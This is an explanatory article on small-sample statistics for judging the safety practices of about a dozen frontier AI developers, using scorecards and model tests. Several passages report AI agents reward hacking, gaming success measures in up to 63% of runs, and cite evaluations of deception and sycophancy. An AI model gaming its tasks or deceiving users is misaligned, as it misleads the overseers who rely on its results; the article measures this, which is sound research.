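# Natural experiments and small-sample inference across a handful of frontier AI developers

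## Why a dozen companies tell so little

About a dozen companies, known as frontier developers, train the world's most capable AI models. They differ a good deal in their safety practices, the steps they take to lower the risk from their models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, paying outside auditors, or writing down in advance when they would withhold a model. A regulator deciding whether to require one of these practices, or a company's board deciding whether to pay for it, needs to know whether it makes a developer's models safer.

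Medical researchers answer questions like this with randomized trials. They randomly assign several hundred patients to receive a drug and several hundred others to receive a placebo, then compare the results. AI companies aren't randomly assigned safety practices, and there are far fewer companies than patients in a trial. Economists who study states or whole industries have the same problem and have built methods for it. Fairly simple arithmetic limits what those methods can show, and the limits are severe for AI.

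### Companies, practices and outcomes

Which companies count as frontier developers is partly a judgement call. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes "frontier" as a label whose meaning shifts, and which lawmakers have defined by the computing power used in training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California and New York use 10^26. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, staff chose nine companies based on a public leaderboard of model quality in April 2026, continued investment and geography: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. They kept DeepSeek even though it then had no model in the top ten. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, which also train large general-purpose models, makes a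 dozen, and no reasonable definition would bring the total to fifty.

Practices are fairly easy to list, and most of the 37 indicators in the index are practices, such as bug bounties, whistleblowing policies and outside testing before release. Outcomes are harder to list. For now, researchers can look at test results (how often a model refuses a harmful request or withstands an attempt to trick it), reported incidents, and release decisions, such as a company's choice to hold a model back.

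All of these measures have problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, found that documented incidents are rising while developers rarely report how their frontier models perform on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standardized tests of things like fairness and safety. Incident counts depend on who is looking, so a company that starts taking incident reporting seriously may well appear to become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot independently verify their claims. Release decisions are closer to what many practices are meant to influence, but there are few of them. They also distort the incident record, because a model that is never released harms no customers, whatever it might have done after release.

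### From a difference to an effect

Suppose four of the nine companies let outside experts test every model before release, and their models then resist misuse better than those of the other five. The board wants to compare those four companies with their counterfactual, which is how their models would have behaved without the outside testing. Nobody can observe that, so the board has to use the other five companies as a substitute, and they may be a poor one.

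The most familiar reason is a confounder, something that affects both whether a company adopts the practice and how its models turn out. Capability is probably the most serious one here. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined a dozen ability tests into one capability score per model and measured how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability across chat models and a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Not every safety benchmark behaves this way, and the models are now old. But if the richest developers build the most capable models and also hire the most outside testers, their models will do better on tests like MT-Bench even if the testers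 achieve nothing. A researcher can try to adjust for capability, but nine companies provide only enough data to adjust for one such factor, perhaps two.

Comparisons also suffer from spillover, which occurs when one company's practice changes how the comparison companies behave. If outside testers at one developer find a way to trick its model and publish it, the other developers patch their models as well, and the measured difference shrinks even though the testing worked. Competition can also cause spillover. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now cite conditions about what competitors do. Once a company's pledge depends on its rivals, there is no clear answer to what would happen if that company alone had the practice.

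A natural response to having few companies is to count models instead, since the nine have released well over a hundred between them. This runs into clustering: observations from one company resemble each other, so they carry less information than their number suggests. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the standard correction for groups of equal size. If each company contributes M models, and ρ is the correlation between models from the same company, the true variance of an estimate exceeds the naive one by a factor of

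1 + (M − 1)ρ

If a sample has 20 models from each of nine companies, and models from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 180 models then provide about as much information as 17.1 independent ones. Doubling the sample to 360 models raises that to only 17.6. Adding more models per company barely helps once each company has a handful.

The correction also assumes that companies are independent of each other, which looks doubtful for AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Agreement was slightly higher between models from the same developer. Accuracy had a larger effect, even across companies, so the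 best models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though leaked answers in the training data may explain some of that.

Neither study measured safety failures. If all nine companies share a flaw equally, it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. But if only some of them share it, perhaps because they trained on the same data, it remains in the difference, and the researcher can easily mistake it for an effect of whatever else those companies have in common.

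Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are events outside their control that change conditions for some companies and not others in a nearly arbitrary way. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, which removes some of the worry about confounders, but the small-sample problem is worse because the order affected only one company.

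### Shuffling the labels

For groups as small as four and five companies, the permutation test is the cleanest way to judge how easily luck could explain a difference between them. It goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose tea-tasting experiment Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025) describe in *Randomization Inference*. A colleague claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four each way, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk first, so someone guessing would have a 1/70 chance, or 1.4%, of getting them all right. That is the p-value for a fully correct answer, meaning the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.

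The test subtracts the average score of the five companies without outside testing from the average of the four that had it (the "treated" companies). It then repeats the calculation for every possible set of four among the nine companies, as if that set had been treated. There are 126 such sets, and the p-value is the share of them that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The real set is always among the 126, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/126, or about 0.8%. This minimum is well below the 5% threshold that researchers usually require.

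The smallest possible p-value depends heavily on the number of treated companies. The p-values here are one-sided, so they count only differences in the practice's favour.

| Treated companies | Possible sets among 9 | Smallest p-value | Possible sets among 12 | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.1% | 12 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 36 | 2.8% | 66 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 84 | 1.2% | 220 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 126 | 0.8% | 495 | 0.2% |

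With only one treated company, the test can never reach the 5% level, however large the effect. If there are eight untreated companies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/9. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) gives the general minimum as 1 divided by one more than the number of untreated units, and puts the requirement for a 5% test at 20 or more untreated units. There are not 20 other frontier developers. A ban on one company's model, or an accident inside one company, always leaves researchers with a single treated company, so they have to get their evidence from somewhere else: a long run of measurements before the event, a weighted mix of other companies built to resemble the affected one (synthetic control), or documents on how a decision came about (process tracing).

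With two treated companies out of nine, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 2.8%, narrowly below the 5% threshold. Detecting harm as well as benefit requires a two-sided test, which Hagemann (2017), in *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small*, constructs by doubling the smaller one-sided p-value. The smallest possible result is then 5.6%, which is above the threshold.

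Even with four of nine companies treated, the test is less forgiving than the table suggests, because a p-value of 0.8% requires every treated company to beat every untreated one. If the researcher uses only the ranking of the nine, the four treated and five untreated companies make 20 head-to-head pairs, and the treated side has to win at least 18 of them for the p-value to fall below 5%. At 17 wins it is 7/126, or 5.6%. One company that does well without the practice, or one that does badly with it, can be enough to push the p-value above 5%.

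Hagemann found in simulations that a version of this test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. That is about the minimum, because six groups can be split into threes in only 20 ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 5%. When one side has more companies than the other, the shuffled results need a correction, since an average over fewer companies is noisier.

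A bigger problem is that the p-value is exact only if, absent any effect, every relabelling was as likely as the real one. Fisher ensured this by shuffling the cups, but companies choose their own practices. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tend to adopt any practice that becomes available, most of the 126 sets were never realistic possibilities, and a p-value of 1/126 only describes how unusual the real split would be under random assignment. The test still has some use as a filter, because a difference that random assignment would often produce is weak evidence for anything, but a difference that passes may still be due to a confounder.

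### What nine companies could detect

P-values guard against false alarms. With so few companies the likelier mistake is to miss a practice that works. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a comparison of two averages, the smallest difference that meets that aim is roughly

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

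where s is the standard deviation among companies in the same group, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for a two-sided 5% test) and 0.84 (for 80% power). Five companies against four gives 1.9 standard deviations. But the researcher has to estimate s from the same nine companies, and allowing for that pushes the figure to about 2.2.

An effect of two standard deviations is enormous, since it would mean that the average company with the practice does better than about 98% of the companies one could expect to see without it. Social scientists tend to call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect, and a study of five companies against four would detect an effect of that size less than one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 26 companies in each group.

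Low power also means that statistically significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. With nine companies, an observed difference must be about 1.6 estimated standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.8 standard deviations, the studies that detect it will mostly be those that overstate it by a factor of about two.

Running more tests does not enlarge the sample of companies. A researcher who gives each model a million prompts can measure every company's score to three decimals, but still has only nine companies to compare.

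Incidents look more promising, since one company can have many. Suppose a practice halves the rate of incidents, and compare two groups of companies whose products get the same amount of use. If λ incidents are expected in the group without the practice, λ/2 are expected in the other. Counts of independent events have a variance equal to their mean, so the difference between the two counts has a mean of λ/2 and a standard deviation of √(1.5λ). To detect the halving with 80% power, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations. That gives λ = 6 × 2.8², or about 47 expected incidents in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. With smaller counts, chance can easily look like a halved rate. Two groups with identical rates would split 15 incidents at least as unevenly as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time.

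A count of 47 may be feasible for minor incidents. But most of these practices aim to prevent severe harms, and everyone hopes the count of those stays near zero, which would leave too few for this method to work. The calculation also assumes that incidents arrive independently, which they probably don't, since one flaw in a popular product can cause a burst of them. If such bursts double the variance, the required counts also double, to about 94 against 47.

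### When the standard test misfires

The limits of the permutation test are at least easy to see. Ordinary regression software will print a tiny p-value for a single treated company, and that p-value will usually be wrong. Alvarez and colleagues use a simulation to show how wrong in the May 2026 draft of their survey. They drew outcomes for 100 untreated units and between one and five treated ones from the same bell curve, so the treatment had no effect. Then they ran the usual test at the 5% level, with the standard errors that economists use when some observations may be noisier than others. A sound test would reject the true hypothesis of no effect 5% of the time.

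| Treated units | True variance ÷ average estimated variance | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.73 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.86 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.32 | 15% |

The reason lies in the variance of the estimated effect:

σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated units, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome within each group. The test estimates σ₁² from the treated units alone. When there is only one, it equals its own group's average, so the software estimates σ₁² as zero and the first term vanishes. The estimated variance is then σ₀²/100, when the true variance is σ₁² + σ₀²/100. If the two groups have equal variances, the estimate is about a hundred times too small and the standard error ten times too small. Any difference bigger than a fifth of its real standard error then counts as significant, which happens 84% of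 the time even when the treatment has no effect. With two treated units, the software can estimate σ₁², but only poorly.

Adding untreated companies as controls, even a thousand small AI firms, would shrink the second term but not the first. Alvarez and colleagues stress that the number of treated units matters, not their share of the total. They also warn that their simulation is fairly favorable, and that the error with five treated units is not guaranteed to stay at 15% in other settings.

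The obvious fix is to assume that treated and untreated units are equally noisy and estimate one variance from all of them. This works in the simulation, even with one treated unit, because all the simulated units are equally noisy by design. For AI companies, it would mean assuming that Anthropic's results vary as much as Mistral's. The same problem affects difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in treated and untreated units. When only one company is treated, Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting the usual clustered standard errors.

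### When the companies are the whole population

Someone might object that standard errors are for samples, and that if these nine or twelve companies are all the frontier developers, there is nothing to be uncertain about.

The objection is right for questions that only describe the group observed. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a researcher who has data on all 50 American states and wants to know how average earnings differ between states with a high minimum wage and the rest. The researcher can compute that difference exactly, so its standard error should be zero. Likewise, if the models of four companies score ten points higher on average than those of the other five, that difference is exact apart from errors in the scoring.

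Even with data on every state, we can't be sure that the minimum wage caused the difference. Each state has two potential outcomes, its earnings with the higher minimum wage and its earnings without it, and we only ever observe one of them. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) gives the example of a grocery store that has a record of every purchase by every shopper. The effect of anything the store did to only some of its shoppers is still uncertain. This is assignment uncertainty (economists say "design-based"), which comes from not knowing what the observed units would have done under the other treatment. It differs from sampling uncertainty, which comes from units that nobody observed.

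For a regulator asking about these companies in these years, assignment uncertainty is the relevant kind, and sampling uncertainty makes little sense. One defensible way to keep the sampling view is to treat the actual history as one draw from many possible histories. Alvarez and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote in 1944 of "an infinity of possible decisions" behind a single observed population. The approach seems reasonable if the question is about the next generation of models from the same companies, since luck in training and in the market will affect those models too. But it requires a believable model of that luck, and nine companies can hardly provide enough data to build one.

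Assignment uncertainty can be wide with so few units. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (Kline and Masten, 2025) works through a made-up example with six units and outcomes between 0 and 1. The three treated units score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the three untreated units score 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the averages differ by 0.67. The true average effect is 0.55, but a researcher can't know that from the six observed scores. Filling in the six missing outcomes with the worst and best possible values puts the average effect anywhere from −1/6 to 5/6. Even though every treated unit scores far above every untreated one, these data alone don't show whether the average effect is positive or negative.

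Randomization alone does not narrow that range, because a lottery among six units can easily produce lopsided groups. A researcher also has to assume a limit on how lopsided they are. Suppose each missing average (the treated units' without treatment, and the untreated units' with it) is within K of the average observed for the other group. The lower end of the range is then 0.67 − K, so the effect is positive as long as K is below 0.67. In a randomized experiment, Kline and Masten can calculate how probable an imbalance of that size is. In one of their real applications, with ten units, this guarantees only a 65% probability that the average effect is not negative. When companies choose their own practices, there is no lottery to calculate from, so a researcher has to argue for a value of K based on what each company was like before it adopted the practice and why it adopted it.

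## Scoring the companies and testing their models

The simplest design is to score each company as it is today and compare those that have a given practice with those that don't. Several organizations already publish such scores, so anyone can try this in an afternoon. A natural practice to start with is having a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

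### Nine companies, with and without a framework

For the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and gave it to seven outside experts on machine learning and governance. The experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains and then averaged the domains, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

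| Company | Overall score | Published framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | yes | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | no | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | no | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | no | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | no | no |

All five companies with a framework are among the twelve listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The other four are not listed, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging each of them to publish a framework.

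The five companies with a framework average 1.78 and the four without average 0.64, a gap of about 1.1 points. The permutation test counts how many of the 126 possible sets of five companies would give a gap at least as large if they carried the "framework" label. The gap grows with the set's total score, so a set must total at least 8.92, the score of the real five. Only three sets do. The top five companies in the table total 9.15, replacing Z.ai with Alibaba gives 9.14, and replacing Z.ai with xAI gives the real set. The next highest total, with DeepSeek in that place, is 8.74. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/126, or 2.4%. Doubling it to allow for harm as well as benefit gives 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold.

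A researcher could therefore correctly report that companies with safety frameworks score significantly higher on safety, but this result would provide no evidence about the frameworks' effects.

### Why the gap is not an effect of frameworks

Companies with safety frameworks are likely to score higher because the grade counts the frameworks themselves. Safety Frameworks is one of the six domains, so it makes up a sixth of the overall score. Another domain, Information Sharing, has an indicator for the pledge that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such frameworks.

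Removing the circular part is difficult. The institute publishes a letter grade for each domain, and converting these grades back into points allows the same test on parts of the index. The results are approximate because the letters are coarser than the underlying averages.

| Grades compared | Gap in points | Sets of five with a gap at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| Published overall score | 1.1 | 3 of 126 |
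| Safety Frameworks domain alone | 1.6 | 1 of 126 |
| The other five domains | 1.1 | 3 of 126 |
| Current Harms domain alone | 0.5 | 31 of 126 |

Dropping the Safety Frameworks domain barely changes the result, but this offers little reassurance. Most of what remains still records practices and disclosures, such as whistleblowing policies and reports on dangerous-capability tests, and a company that writes one kind of policy tends to write others. Current Harms is the domain closest to an outcome, since it relies heavily on how models perform on safety benchmarks. On that domain alone, the p-value rises to 25%. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, both earned a C-minus in it, ahead of Meta with a D-minus and xAI with an F.

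Nine companies are too few for this result to show that frameworks achieve nothing, and Current Harms also covers watermarking, privacy and military contracts. One of the institute's reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

The companies also chose whether to have a framework. All five that have one are American or, in the case of London-based Google DeepMind, American-owned. Of the four without one, three are Chinese and the other, Mistral, is French. American companies face different laws, customers and investors, and they publish in the language that most reviewers read. The institute tried to correct for some of this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, which is apparently why Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-minus for frameworks they don't have.

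To control for the owner's nationality, a researcher would shuffle the framework labels only among companies whose owners are from the same country. Since every American-owned company has the label and no other company does, the actual arrangement is the only one possible, and the p-value is 1. A more sophisticated regression doesn't help, because having a framework and being American-owned are the same variable in these data.

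The survey column in the table is perhaps the best warning against treating these correlations as causal. The institute sent all nine companies a 35-question survey. The five that answered hold the top five places, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.8%. That is a stronger result than the one for frameworks, but it is implausible that answering a questionnaire makes a model safer. Companies that answer give reviewers more to credit, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. A large safety staff could also both raise a company's score and make it easier to answer the survey. Each of these explanations could apply to frameworks too.

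How far the reviewers agreed with each other is unknown outside the institute, which keeps their individual grades confidential.

### Sixteen signatories of a White House pledge

With more companies, the p-value can be far smaller. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. Two scorers working independently agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

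Six of the 16 companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and those six had the highest scores. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. The best non-member was IBM with 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. There are 8,008 ways to pick six companies out of 16, and only one gives the top six, so the p-value is 1/8,008, or about 0.01%.

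Circularity is a smaller problem here than in the AI Safety Index. One of the 30 indicators concerned membership of a forum that shares information about risks, and seven companies met it largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. But Amazon and Meta each met 20 indicators and IBM met 16, so removing that indicator doesn't change the order of the two groups.

Again, the tiny p-value rules out only the possibility that Forum memberships were assigned at random, which was already known to be false. The result does show that membership and score are connected somehow. But adding companies only makes the p-value smaller, without making the way companies became members any closer to random.

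Only seven of the 8,008 arrangements remain if we hold one background factor fixed, the wave in which each company signed. The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, were the six Forum members and the startup Inflection. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. None of these nine belonged to the Forum. Wang and colleagues found that the first wave scored 69.0% on average and the second 44.6%. Both waves had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' businesses fitted the commitments better.

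If a researcher shuffles memberships only within each wave, there is nothing to shuffle among the nine later signers, and the arrangements differ only in which of the seven early signers is the non-member. This plausible adjustment reduces the number of possible arrangements from 8,008 to seven. Inflection, the actual non-member, had the lowest score of the seven, at 36.7%, so the p-value is 1/7, or 14%.

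The kind of business a company runs may matter even more. The six members all develop large general-purpose models, whereas some of the others mostly build on models made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point out that securing model weights is an awkward commitment for a company that largely doesn't develop models, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on it. The mismatch could also raise scores, since 14 companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many because they had no audio or image models to watermark. Wealth is a less convincing explanation, since Apple and Nvidia are as rich as any company on the list.

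The Forum may still have improved what its members do, since it publishes technical reports partly to help companies carry out their commitments. Or it may have improved only what they write down. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public evidence, although just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose it got the same zero as one that left them unguarded.

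The study can't show whether signing the commitments made a difference, either. All 16 companies signed, so there is no untreated group, and nobody scored them on the same indicators before July 2023. Some of the practices that earned points may well have existed before the White House asked for them.

### What a document can show

The quality of a company's framework may be a better measure than whether it has one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18% and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54%. Since all twelve companies have a framework, a researcher could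 compare those with strong frameworks to those with weak ones.

But Stelling and colleagues scored only the text, and they acknowledge the limits of doing so. Some companies may do more than they write down, and others do less. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them. The criteria also cover only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for setting capability thresholds even if they are so high that no dangerous model would cross them before release. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell from a company's documents how careful it is.

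Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the best provisions could improve safety substantially, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction." A regulator would want to test that assumption, but can't do so by reading the frameworks.

The scorecards mostly agree, with Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top of all three, but this offers limited reassurance because they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and all three teams read many of the same documents. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third among the twelve. Where the scorecards differ, it is often because they count different things. Meta scores 21% to Google DeepMind's 20% on the text of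 its framework, but well below it on the broader AI Safety Index.

### Testing the models directly

Tests of the models themselves avoid much of this, because a model's answers don't depend on how well its developer writes policies. They also provide more observations. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and in its first week the tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on whether their safeguards hold against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and 20 on reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success without doing the task properly. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

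Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the reward-hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant repeated five times. Some of the results come from Gray Swan's own pages and others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

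| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are far too large to be measurement noise, and they concern what agents did rather than what companies promised. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

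Suppose those seven are the only models OpenAI and Anthropic had in the test. Because the 20 models come from only a handful of developers, the result is weaker evidence that the two companies do something right than a count of models would suggest. Seven models picked at random from the 20 would have a 1 in 77,520 chance of being the top seven. The two news reports and Gray Swan's page name at least seven developers, and two picked at random from seven would have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of being the top two. Even the 4.8% figure overstates the evidence, since nobody singled out these two companies before seeing the results.

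Even if OpenAI and Anthropic are better at preventing reward hacking, the ranking doesn't show which of their practices is responsible. They have the two highest-scoring frameworks, but they also have highly capable models, large safety teams and their own training methods. Google's three results suggest that much depends on the individual model, since its agents cheated in between 8% and 63% of runs under the same company's policies.

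The same week, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a second tracker, the Safety Index, which combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the combined score. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

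Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without any safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This is a sensible way to find out what a determined user could get from each model, but it complicates comparisons between companies with and without frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have frameworks and sell access to closed models, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have no framework and release their weights. Part of any gap between the two groups would therefore come from the classifiers.

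### How much 78 reports are worth

Results for models from the same company are still correlated, so the effective sample size is the 78 reports in Gray Swan's tracker divided by the design effect, 1 + (M − 1)ρ. Here M is the number of models per company, and ρ is the correlation between results for models from the same company. If the reports came from ten companies in equal numbers, M would be 7.8.

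| Correlation within a company (ρ) | Design effect | 78 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 78 independent models |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 10 |

If results from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, the 78 reports provide about as much information as 18 independent models. Testing more models from the same ten companies could not raise that effective number above 20, because it approaches the number of companies divided by the correlation.

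Nobody has published a good estimate of ρ for safety tests. A standard calculation on the seven scores above from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gives about 0.2. Taking logarithms first, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 30% to 60%, gives about 0.8. Seven models are far too few to settle the value of ρ, and news reports tend to pick out the extremes. Still, the choice of scale alone changes the value of the tracker from 33 models to 12.

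Even the low end of that range is too optimistic for a practice that a company adopts for all its models at once, such as a whistleblowing policy. Such a practice varies only across the ten companies. If five of them have it, there are 252 ways to assign the label, whether the tracker covers 78 models or 7,800. The confounders also operate at the company level, so adding models would not remove them. Adding developers would help somewhat. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which follows models from 15 developers, though many of the additional companies are further from the frontier.

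Clustering instead helps the researcher when a practice varies between models inside one company. Suppose every company let outside experts test half of its models before release and skipped the other half. A researcher could then compare tested and untested models from the same developer, and whatever those models have in common would cancel out. The variance would be multiplied by 1 − ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 the 78 reports would be worth 156 independent ones. But a company might choose to test the models it worried about most, so the researcher would still need some reason to think the two halves were alike.

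### Whether safety scores measure one thing

All of these comparisons need an outcome measure, and so far each has used whatever score was available. This would matter little if safety were a single quality that every test captured slightly differently. In an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers examined this by running 13 OpenAI models through 33 evaluations of things like deception, reward hacking, factual accuracy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They calculated how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

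The average correlation was 0.107. To test whether chance could explain this, the scores on each evaluation were shuffled among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the shuffled averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The correlation is therefore larger than chance would likely produce, but it is weak. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.107 means that two evaluations agree on which of two models is safer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

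Some of the agreement comes from capability. After Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the part of each score that science, mathematics and coding tests could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063, still above what shuffling produced. They also found that the best single underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. When they used that factor to predict the ranking on an evaluation they had left out, the prediction correlated with the real ranking at 0.288 on average. Squaring that figure implies that all the other evaluations together can account for about 8% of the variation in one evaluation's ranking.

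Even tests of the same behavior can give different results. Two evaluations of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly with each other, although two tests of sycophancy did. This is relevant to the headline claim of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a news report on Gray Swan's results. The claim has some experimental support. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model's low score on one cheating test is a poor guide to its score on another.

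The figure of 0.107 may be too low for comparisons between companies. All 13 models came from OpenAI, and correlations shrink among similar things, just as height predicts little among professional basketball players. On Gray Swan's tracker, the chemical, biological and reward-hacking tests all put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol ahead of Gemini 4 Neon.

In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, the letter grades in the six domains have an average correlation of about 0.85 across nine companies. This must be partly because companies differ more than successive OpenAI models do. But expert reviewers' good impression of a company in one domain may also influence their grades in others, and all six domains draw on what the company discloses. Current Harms, which includes benchmark results, has the weakest correlations with the other domains. The high correlations don't necessarily mean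 that the index measures safety more reliably than a set of tests that disagree.

Weak correlations between outcomes mean that a safety practice's effect on one is a poor guide to its effect on the others. A practice that halves reward hacking may do nothing about biological misuse. Weak correlations also make it easy to find effects that aren't there. If Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks were independent and a practice affected none of them, a researcher who tested all 17 at the 5% level would have a 58% chance of at least one significant result. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the outcome before looking at the scores, or by averaging many tests, though the average will mix different things.

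Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment that outsiders could not have run. They trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but replaced 5% of one model's ordinary training data with examples that rewarded traits like honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. A third model, whose extra examples all concerned health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including a test of cheating in code.

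Both models came from one developer and differed in one known respect, so the usual confounders don't affect the comparison. Some clustering remains because all 53 evaluations compare the same two models. The error bars reflect variation among test questions but not random differences between training runs, though the health version also improved, which partly eases that concern.

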